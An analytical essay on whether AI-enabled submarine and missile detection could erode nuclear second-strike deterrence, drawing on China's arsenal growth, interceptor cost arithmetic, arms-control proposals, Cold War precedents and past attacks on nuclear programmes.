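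Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China is expanding its arsenal mainly because it fears for the survival of its forces. Some American officials and analysts believe instead that it wants parity with the United States, or that it is preparing to coerce its neighbours or fight a limited nuclear war. On Zhang's account, Chinese leaders have always sized their arsenal against whichever country they saw as the main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building up its arsenal and producing fissile material, although it could hardly have retaliated against the United States, then nearly an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary. Chinese leaders decided the size of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16, when they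 were most concerned about American counterforce and missile defence.

The halt in the 1980s is good evidence for Zhang's view, because a government set on matching the superpowers would have continued. But China was much poorer then, so its past restraint doesn't prove it will stop again.

The numbers also make sense as a response to counterforce combined with missile defence. The United States has 44 homeland interceptors, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Suppose that 100 Chinese warheads could reach the United States and an attack destroyed 90 of them. The defence could fire four interceptors at each of the remaining ten, with about a two-thirds chance of stopping them all. With 600 warheads and the same 90 percent loss, 60 would survive and about 36 would get through, which would be catastrophic. Real warheads would probably travel with decoys, which would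 help China in both cases.

Silos are easy to find and therefore vulnerable to accurate warheads, but they can absorb enemy warheads and hold missiles that China would launch on warning. China has built much of the hardware for such a fast response but does not appear to have adopted the practice. Launching on warning requires the warheads to be on the missiles, and China still seems to store nearly all of them separately. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi's purge of military leaders, including those of the missile force, makes it unlikely that he would hand over the warheads in peacetime.

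There is little evidence for Chinese nuclear parity with the United States. The Pentagon once projected 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, which would be less than half the current American stockpile. Its recent reports omit that figure, though it still expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues add that American forecasts have often been too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon's count was in the low 200s.

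Fear of counterforce is the best-supported motive for China's build-up, but the other explanations could also be partly true. A secure deterrent would let China take greater risks in a conflict over Taiwan, so its leaders may have wanted both safety and more freedom to threaten their neighbours. Recent AI can't have caused the build-up, because the main decisions came in 2015–16. The case is instead evidence of how a rich nuclear state responds to the wider counterforce threat that AI is becoming part of. China responded with a build-up that has taken years, and its stockpile has grown by an average of about 47 warheads a year since 2019.

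### The case that deterrence will hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will break nuclear deterrence, though they think it may cause an arms race. They agree that software could combine faint signals from many sensors. But water still blocks most signals, and the defender can respond with simple measures such as netting over roads. An attacker would also have to defeat every kind of force at about the same time. Suppose it had a 95 percent chance of defeating the submarines, and the same chance against the mobile launchers and the silos. If these chances were independent, it would have an 86 percent chance of defeating all three, which leaves a one in seven chance of retaliation.

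The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the real targets. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To attack, the president would have to believe that no Chinese deception had misled the system, and risk the country's survival on that belief.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that AI may favour the side that hides. In the interview, Lalwani cites his view that states could use AI to design better deceptions, which would offset improvements in surveillance. Winter-Levy gives the example of playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Suppose China has five SSBNs at sea and puts out 20 decoys that sound exactly like them. If ten American SSNs each follow a different contact, chosen at random, the chance that they follow all five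 real submarines is about 1 in 200. The hunters might eventually notice that a decoy never slows down or changes depth, or that it repeats the same machinery noise. AI could make such giveaways rarer by varying the decoy's sound and route.

The best reason to think AI will help the hider is that decoys only have to leave the hunters unsure, while the hunters have to be right about every contact. This argument is weaker if the defender can't judge how good its decoys are. China can test its decoys against its own classifiers, but American classifiers may use a clue that Chinese engineers never thought of. The United States would have a strong reason to keep that clue secret, so China might trust decoys that no longer work.

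Geist also argues that some of the search problems may be too hard for any computer, even with advanced AI. Winter-Levy says he might not go that far. His caution seems right, since an attacker only needs a solution that works against a particular rival's forces, not a perfect one for every possible search, and good intelligence can make the narrower problem much easier.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument depends most on whether rivals can adapt as fast as AI gives one state new military advantages. If they can't, there will be periods when they are vulnerable, even if they would have caught up eventually. Winter-Levy thinks politics and bureaucracy would slow the attacker too, because armed forces rarely adopt a technology as fast as engineers invent it.

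### When one side can build far more cheaply

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that a disarming strike is out of reach today but argues that the main obstacle is cost, which AI could reduce. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends on missiles, so the rival can defeat missile defence by building more of them. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would need to spend only ten cents for each of those dollars. A state with that advantage could afford to stop whatever missiles survived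 its first strike, and its rival couldn't overcome the defence by building more.

The example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. Elsewhere in the same article, Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by an order of magnitude, or about tenfold. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and neither side would have an advantage. The ratio also depends on how many interceptors it takes to stop one missile:

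| Interceptors needed for one $1 million missile | At $10 million each | At $1 million | At $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 that never misses | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 4 with a 55% chance each, for a 96% chance of a hit | $40 million | $4 million | $400,000 |
| 11, for one warhead and ten convincing decoys | $110 million | $11 million | $1.1 million |
| 1,600 in orbit | $16 billion | $1.6 billion | $160 million |

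The last row uses an estimate from *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong. The United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile as it climbed, because nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. At that rate, the roughly 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale imagines could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area, which might be enough to deal with the survivors of a very successful first strike. But even at the lowest interceptor price, each further missile added at the same site would cost the defender $1 million and the attacker $160 million. In Pimpale's scenario, cheap interceptors would therefore help to finish off a force that was already nearly destroyed, but they would not make it futile for the defender to build more missiles.

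Pimpale supports the predicted savings with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a half to two-thirds. A tenfold saving would also require other spending, including materials, components and factory labour, to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that the price of components also covers a lot of office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This is a fair point about equipment made in small numbers.

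The argument about design costs applies less well to the enormous production runs in Pimpale's scenario. A $1 billion design adds $10 million to the price of each interceptor in a run of 100, but only $10,000 in a run of 100,000. Mass production would therefore remove most of the design cost per unit even without AI, and a rival with large factories could spread the design cost of its missiles in the same way. Pimpale says China has the stronger industrial base.

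A smaller saving could still matter against a small arsenal. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A tenfold reduction would bring the cost to about $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily pay. North Korea would then have to build more missiles, use decoys or find another way to deliver its weapons.

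Lower costs don't remove physical limits either. Pimpale expects laser satellites to detect submarines down to 200 metres. But at the absorption rate in the earlier example, only about one part in 200,000 of the light would remain after travelling to that depth and back. Lower prices would help more with floating sensors and underwater drones.

### Whether the defender would have time

Pimpale's timetable for AI itself already looks cautious. He expected AI systems to complete multi-day software tasks on their own in the early 2030s. METR, which tests AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

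Building weapons also involves physical tests, which AI can't speed up as much. Suppose a programme takes ten years, including four for flight tests and construction. If AI made the other six years of work ten times faster, the programme would still take 4.6 years, and even unlimited intelligence couldn't bring it below four. Pimpale accepts this limit and estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. In that time, China would add about 95 to 235 warheads at its recent average pace, and it could build decoys much faster.

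The defender could also respond without building anything. Pimpale thinks an attack would be most feasible in peacetime, when nearly all Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are in their garrisons and the attacker has to find only a few submarines. A state that kept a tenth of its launchers in the field at all times would remove much of that opportunity. For China, that would mean about 13 mobile intercontinental launchers. They would need warheads on board to be useful, so Beijing would have to accept a greater risk of accident or theft and trust its officers more than it seems to now.

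The defender's own AI matters even more. Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months and that a disarming strike would take at least two years to prepare. China would therefore have similar design tools long before the American system was ready. Pimpale thinks the lead could widen, because governments would guard their secrets more closely and AI would speed up its own development. His scenario depends on the lead widening, which is possible but not certain.

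*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the middle position that nuclear weapons buy time, but that this time is valuable only to a state that can use it to improve its own AI. On that reasoning, the United States would probably fail to disarm China, which has its own AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it would fall behind over the years, and the smaller nuclear states would be even easier to overcome. The essay may exaggerate Russia's handicap, because the best freely downloadable models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading ones, and Russian engineers can use them to design jammers and decoys. Russia would find it harder to match its rivals' computing power and factories.

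On this evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument about Russia and China over the next several years. Pimpale identifies a real danger for states with few missiles and little AI of their own. His prediction about how governments will behave is also more reliable than his prediction about interceptors. He expects governments to build more weapons, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning if they merely believe an AI advantage is coming. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have similar fears.

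### What an agreement could check

States could also agree not to threaten each other's retaliatory forces. Gottemoeller proposes three kinds of agreement:

- Sanctuary: nuclear states would promise not to target one another's second-strike forces.
- Predictability: they would exchange information, discuss how to keep those forces safe and set up secure links between leaders.
- Limits on weapons and technologies: these could include verifiable restrictions that make the promise of sanctuary more believable.

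Sanctuary could mean keeping SSNs out of the waters where a rival's SSBNs patrol. A similar promise could cover NC3. Pimpale suggests caps on satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. These ideas differ mainly in how well a suspicious rival could check them:

| Agreement | What a rival could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No hunting in SSBN patrol areas | Intruders that cross its sensors | A quiet SSN that gets past them |
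| No attacks on NC3 | Strikes on satellites, radars or command posts | Hidden access to a network |
| A cap on radar satellites | Their number and orbits | How well software reads their images |
| A cap on interceptors | Launch sites, flight tests and large factories | Interceptors disguised as other satellites |
| Limits on military AI | Large computing centres | Copies of a model and what people use them for |

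Nuclear arms control has relied on things that inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for AI. An inspector who examined a sonar classifier couldn't prove what it would detect at sea, or that its owner had no better version elsewhere. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate.

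Limits on hardware are therefore more practical than limits on software. Radar satellites are still difficult to limit, because the satellites that might expose missile launchers can also confirm that a rival is keeping to a treaty. Gottemoeller expects better sensing and data analysis to improve verification. A treaty could use them to count launchers at their bases while keeping patrol positions secret. Decoys make counting harder, since the better they fool an attacker, the more likely they are to confuse an inspector. States would probably have to declare their decoys or keep them out of the places where inspectors count.

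A promise not to hack NC3 would be nearly impossible to verify, but it could still have some value. A state caught hacking it would have broken an explicit promise, and commanders would have a clear reason to order their intelligence services to stay out. The promise would offer little protection against a government already planning an attack.

Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign an arms control agreement, because only the weaker side would gain. He argues that arms control has worked only when both sides gave something up. If Gottemoeller is right that all the major nuclear states will lose their secure forces at about the same time, they will all have something to gain from an agreement. Even a state with a clear lead has a reason to negotiate if its rival would otherwise adopt launch on warning, since an accidental launch could destroy the leading state's cities.

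### Arms control in late 2026

Nothing has replaced New START. When it expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia had reportedly reached an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. By August there was no dialogue, and Moscow saw no point in proposing anything more, according to Kommersant (2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

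On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and made no commitment to reduce their arsenals. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. The Arms Control Association (2026), in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient". The three countries have held another nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

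The new dialogue could cover secure links between leaders, or promises to stay out of one another's command networks, without first agreeing on warhead limits. The Arms Control Association wants the five states to go further by freezing the size of their nuclear forces and adding no warheads to existing long-range weapons. Outsiders could check much of a freeze on launchers by satellite, but counting the warheads on each missile would require inspections. A freeze would also stop China from expanding its arsenal, the measure it has relied on most, while leaving the United States free to build better sensors and more interceptors. China would have a stronger reason to accept a freeze that also capped interceptors.

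## What have states done when their nuclear forces became vulnerable?

The closest parallel to an AI system that can find missile submarines is the American effort to track Soviet ones during the Cold War. The Soviet Union responded to that effort, and later to President Reagan's missile defence plan, mainly by changing its own forces. Other states have attacked nuclear programmes more than a dozen times, but nearly always in countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

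### Soviet submarines under American watch

Around 1960 the Soviet Union's nuclear forces were easy targets. Its bombers were not on alert, and crews needed six to eight hours to load them, according to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. American satellites began to photograph the whole country in the summer of 1960. Over the following decade the Soviets built many more missile silos, hardened them, and cut the time they needed to launch in a crisis from hours to minutes.

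In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also tried a quicker remedy by moving medium-range missiles to Cuba. He did this partly to protect the island and partly to make up for a shortage of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The crisis that followed brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than any sabotage of a weapons project has.

Early Soviet SSBNs carried short-range missiles, so those based in the western Soviet Union had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States listened for them with SOSUS, a network of hydrophones on the seabed. Warmth speeds up sound near the surface and pressure speeds it up at great depth, so it travels slowest in between. Sound bends towards this slow layer and can travel along it for hundreds of miles with little loss.

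SOSUS gave only a rough position for a Soviet submarine, so the US Navy sent aircraft or an SSN to search the area. An SSN then followed the submarine, sometimes for its whole patrol. If the SSN lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the submarine again. American SSNs followed so closely that they collided with Soviet submarines at least three times in 1970 alone.

The United States also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which revealed the timing and tactics of patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy knew exactly which Soviet submarines were in port and had attack submarines trailing those at sea. As a former commander, he may have overstated the fleet's success, and much of the evidence that could test his claim is still secret.

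Moscow learned about some of this from a spy ring inside the US Navy. Its leader, John Walker, sold the Soviets secret codes from the late 1960s until 1985. Little is public about the options that Soviet leaders discussed, but their main changes are well known:

- Longer range: the Delta-class SSBNs of the 1970s could hit the United States from waters near home, so they no longer had to pass the American sensors.
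- Bastions: Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines could protect the Deltas there, and the water was too shallow for sound to travel as far as it did in the deep Atlantic.
- Quieting: Soviet shipyards made quieter propellers, partly with milling machines that a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, sold them in breach of Western export controls.

Not all of these changes were reactions to American trailing. Soviet engineers had begun work on the Delta's missile in the mid-1960s, before Walker started spying, and a longer range would have been useful even without the trailing.

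The United States responded by building ships that towed long sonar arrays close to the bastions, developing seabed sensors it could lay at short notice, and trying to detect the Deltas as they left port. In its Maritime Strategy of 1986, it openly planned to attack Soviet SSBNs in their bastions during a war. Stefanick counts 96 American SSNs in 1985, nearly twice the recent number, so the threat was serious. Yet there is no public evidence that the Soviet Union attacked SOSUS in peacetime, even though the network depended on fixed cables and shore stations.

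The competition on land was similar. As American warheads became accurate enough to destroy silos, the Soviet Union put missiles on trains and trucks. The United States then spent heavily on a stealthy high-altitude drone to track the launchers from inside Soviet airspace, but the Cold War ended before the drone was ready. When American intelligence reportedly found a way to block Moscow's launch orders, the Soviets apparently fixed the weakness that made this possible.

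The Soviet Union could be patient about the vulnerability of its submarines because it also had a large force of land-based nuclear missiles. Britain has none, so the Soviet example is weaker evidence of how a British government would respond if a rival could reliably follow its one submarine on patrol.

### The Soviet response to Star Wars

In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a programme to research ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, including from space. Soviet leaders already thought new American missiles could destroy much of their force. They accused the United States of wanting to strike first and then stop whatever the Soviets fired back.

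Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's head of defence industry:

| Date | Soviet response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 1983 | A draft treaty against space weapons, and a halt to tests of anti-satellite weapons | The halt was still in force in 1989 |
| July 1985 | Two large research programmes to match SDI, on the ground and in space | Work on the main space laser had stopped by September 1987 |
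| July 1987 | Plans for missiles and silos that could defeat the American defences | Nothing built as planned, but some of the research continued |
| July 1987 | Weapons to destroy the American satellites | One system entered service in 1991 and left it in 1993 |

A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov soon concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still used SDI to win money for its own projects, many of which it had started in the 1970s. One result was Skif-DM, a spacecraft meant to prepare for an orbiting laser. By its launch in May 1987, the government was more interested in arms control and had cancelled most of the experiments on board. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Podvig thinks this failure probably saved Moscow from a diplomatic setback.

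The 1987 plans were cheaper and mostly used proven technology. Missiles would burn their fuel faster, leaving less time to shoot at them, and would rotate so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. Engineers also studied replacing the single second stage of the large SS-18 missile with eight small ones. If the defence had a 90 percent chance of stopping each stage, at least one of the eight would get through 57 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single stage. The defence would also need eight times as many shots.

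Confidence in these countermeasures made it easier for Soviet leaders to negotiate. In 1986 they had refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan limited SDI, but they effectively dropped that demand in 1987. Podvig concludes that SDI had made arms control harder, and finds no evidence that responding to it added much to Soviet military spending.

The anti-satellite weapons are the part of the Soviet response most relevant to preventive action. At one point planners discussed putting up to 100 interceptors on missiles in silos. They were preparing to destroy the American system after the United States had deployed it. Podvig describes no plan to attack the laboratories or factories that were developing it. A secret sabotage plan might not appear in the papers of a defence-industry adviser, but the Soviet Union had little need of one, because SDI was far from working and its satellites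 would have been within reach of Soviet weapons.

A working AI system for finding submarines might give less warning than SDI did and offer no target as visible. The Soviet response to SDI therefore shows how a state behaves when it has time and believes in its countermeasures, but not what it would do without them.

As far as is publicly known, the Soviet Union did not attack the American capabilities that threatened its nuclear forces in peacetime, whether when its bombers were exposed in 1960, when American attack submarines (SSNs) trailed its submarines, or when it faced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Three cases are too few to rule much out. Even if threatened states attacked 60 percent of the time, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing no attacks in three cases. These cases also involve the same two rivals. The public record may omit successful sabotage, since both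 sides might keep it secret, and if an attack had led to all-out nuclear war, few people might have survived to study it.

### China before and after its first bomb

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China, which was about to become a nuclear power. Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* to show how seriously President Kennedy took the idea. He wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear sites.

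In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and predicted that having the bomb would make China "more restrained". In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy doubted that aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the site at Baotou without being shot down. In December the American military chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

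Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the main case against attacking:

1. A few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory.
2. American intelligence might not have found all the important sites.
3. An attack would gain perhaps four or five years. China would probably start again underground, behind stronger air defences.
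4. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

He accepted that a successful attack could also discourage India and Japan from building bombs. But he thought the threat was too small to justify the risk, and preferred to keep covert sabotage in reserve in case China attacked a neighbour. His first argument addresses the commitment problem, because a rising state's promises matter less if its new weapon will not greatly increase its power.

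Events supported Johnson's doubts about intelligence. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and suspected that Baotou had a reactor. The Baotou plant made nuclear fuel components, and China was building its reactor at Jiuquan. The first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Johnson himself thought might never be finished. The plant had begun producing bomb-grade uranium in January 1964. In late August analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but it tested one on 16 October. A successful raid on Baotou that year might have started a war without stopping the test.

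Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, was facing an election and had no Soviet partner for an attack. After China's nuclear test, he looked for ways to slow the Chinese programme through trade controls, but in effect decided to accept a nuclear China.

By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering a strike on China. In March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on the disputed river island of Zhenbao, and the fighting spread along the border. The Soviet Union proposed talks and hinted several times that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear sites. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) finds that Chinese leaders dismissed these threats until 27 August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to an attack. China agreed to talks a few weeks later.

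The threats succeeded in that sense, but they also frightened the Chinese leadership more than Moscow probably intended. Mao Zedong and his colleagues came to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack, and they left Beijing in mid-October. A Soviet planner would have wanted China's nuclear weapons to stay where they were, but on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so.

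It is unclear how close the Soviet Union came to attacking, or how much China's few nuclear weapons deterred it. Gerson argues that Chinese leaders had little confidence in those weapons and relied mainly on their huge army and the prospect of a long conventional war. That prospect would not reliably deter a distant rival that had no plan to invade Russia or China.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

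When states did attack, they usually chose a site whose loss would delay the whole project. The earliest target was a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which German scientists needed for their reactor. Even with one obvious target, the Allies had to attack repeatedly. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes how British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942, bombers set production back by a few months in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the heavy water away in 1944.

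Later attackers had better weapons, but their results also varied:

| Target | Method | Military response | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air raid | None against Israel at the time | Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in secret |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israeli air raid | None | Syria bulldozed the site and did not rebuild the reactor |
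| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 | Stuxnet malware | No open use of force | Iran replaced the damaged machines |
| Several sites in Iran, June 2025 | Israeli and American air and missile strikes | Missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar | Inspectors lost track of Iran's most enriched uranium |

Iranian aircraft had already tried to destroy Osirak in September 1980 but did little damage. The Israeli raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Its wider effect is still disputed because Iraq then developed other routes to a bomb. An attack on a known nuclear project can lead a state to hide the next one. During the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped American bombing partly because the United States didn't know where they were, or even that they existed.

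The Syrian raid is the best example of a successful strike. The reactor was not yet running, Syria had no other known route to a bomb, and few governments condemned Israel. President George W. Bush had refused to order a US attack. He thought the strike would be militarily easy but that bombing a country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback".

Stuxnet is closer to the sabotage of a software project. The malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens looked normal. It wrecked roughly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on banks in the United States, but Iran did not retaliate openly with force. Secrecy probably helped prevent open retaliation, since Iran could not at first be sure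 it had been attacked.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces, and killed senior commanders and scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a site at Isfahan. The strikes heavily damaged equipment, but afterwards international inspectors could not account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. About eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a larger scale.

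Iran was a harder target than Syria partly because it had dispersed its programme. Fuhrmann, writing well before these attacks, listed six facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy. If each attack had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying all six would be 53 percent. AI models are even easier to disperse because a developer can copy them.

None of these governments had nuclear weapons, so their restraint and Iran's limited options for responding in 2025 are weak evidence of how the United States, Russia or China would react to an attack on a military project.

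### When leaders choose to attack

Fuhrmann's survey covers more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities over about 70 years. Most took place during wars. By a rough count, four happened in peacetime: the two Israeli raids and the American-led strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998. The survey also describes about nine occasions when governments seriously considered a peacetime attack but did not carry it out. Governments therefore attacked in about three of every ten known peacetime cases in which they seriously considered it. The true rate is probably lower, because plans are easier to keep secret than air raids.

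Fuhrmann found no peacetime attacks on states that already had nuclear weapons, only discussions and plans. Some Americans called for attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969, and Libya hoped to hit Israel's Dimona reactor in 1981. Iraq did fire missiles at Dimona during the 1991 war, but they missed by a wide margin. A statistical analysis published by the Rising Powers Initiative similarly found that a country's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to the bomb, then falls sharply once it has one.

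In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. A state was more likely to do so if it had fought the other country before, if that country was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign policies diverged.

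The effect of past fighting is statistically significant but imprecisely estimated. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate, 2.84 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.01. The 95 percent range is about 0.9 to 4.8, so the true effect could be less than a third of the estimate or well above it. Rerunning the analysis can't show whether the right cases were chosen or whether they were coded correctly.

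In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers, but individual cases suggest otherwise. India called off a raid on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation, and the likely military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. The discrepancy may arise because the data include attacks that governments only considered, and leaders who fear the consequences may still ask for a plan before deciding not to use it.

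The retaliation in these data is also almost entirely conventional, since the targets had no nuclear weapons, so the study gives no reason to think that nuclear retaliation would fail to deter. Its findings about threat are easier to apply to AI. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, China is authoritarian, and their foreign policies diverge, so American leaders would probably at least consider acting against a Chinese project that threatened U.S. submarines. The past war and the divergent foreign policies would also give Chinese leaders reason to consider acting against an American project.

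### Attacks on sensors and nuclear bombers

A few recent incidents involved targets closer to those a threatened nuclear state might choose. In April 2021 an underwater research network off northern Norway stopped sending data. Its sensors recorded underwater sounds, including those of fish and currents, and could also detect passing submarines. Later that year its operators found that more than 4 km of cable was missing from the seabed. Suspicion fell on Russia, whose submarines use those waters, but investigators never publicly established who was responsible.

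If this was sabotage, it was an inexpensive way to disable a sensor network. But fishing gear or an anchor could also have done the damage. These cause most of the 150 to 200 faults that the world's communication cables suffer each year, so a saboteur can easily pass off an attack as an accident. This uncertainty would be dangerous in a crisis, because a navy that lost a line of sensors to a trawler might think an enemy had cut it to move submarines through undetected. Norway did not retaliate, but its observatory was not used to protect a nuclear force or to target one.

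Ukraine has openly attacked Russian nuclear forces and their sensors. In May 2024 its drones damaged a missile-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. On 1 June 2025 it launched 117 small drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases, some of which were thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of them, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

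Russia responded to the raid on its bombers with more missile and drone attacks on Ukraine. It did not use nuclear weapons, even though its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to attacks on military sites whose loss would disrupt its ability to retaliate. The raid shows that a nuclear power can lose some of its nuclear-capable weapons without treating the loss as the start of a disarming strike.

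Several things made it easier for Russia to show restraint. It had been using these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had an obvious motive for the raid besides disarming Russia. Russia would still have had its land-based missiles and submarines even if it had lost every bomber. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons to follow up such an attack. If the United States had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether it would attack their missile silos next.

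An attack on a rival's detection software would be less alarming than the bomber raid in one respect, because it would leave the rival's nuclear weapons untouched. But if that software shared a network with the systems that protect the rival's submarines, the rival could still misjudge the attacker's aim. No publicly known case has tested how a nuclear state would react to such an attack.

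## Would a rival see the capability coming, and could it stop it?

Before a state can decide to sabotage a rival's submarine-hunting system, it must know the system exists and have some idea of how well it works. Such a system has five main parts: sensors, training data, the trained model, the communications that carry its results, and weapons. Some of these take a decade to build and are easy to photograph from space. The trained model, where AI makes the most difference, is harder to detect because it can fit on a single disk.

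### How visible each part is

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. The last row covers secret access to a rival's nuclear command network (NC3). Such access can threaten a deterrent without any sensors.

| Part | Would a rival see it? | Time to build | Delay from sabotage | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-wide sensor network | Yes, in outline | Ten years or more | Months to years if the damage is widespread | Moderate, higher in a crisis |
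| Radar satellites | Yes | Several years | Long for a few large satellites, short for thousands of small ones | High |
| Training data | Partly | Years | Little, once the owner has copies | Low |
| Trained model | Hardly at all | Weeks to months | Days if there are backups | Low, unless it shares a network with nuclear forces |
| Communications | Partly | Years | Days to months | High if they also carry nuclear orders |
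| Weapons | Mostly | Most already exist | Little | Very high |
| Secret access to NC3 | No | Unknown | Lasting, if the victim repairs the flaw | Low, since the victim repairs only its own system |

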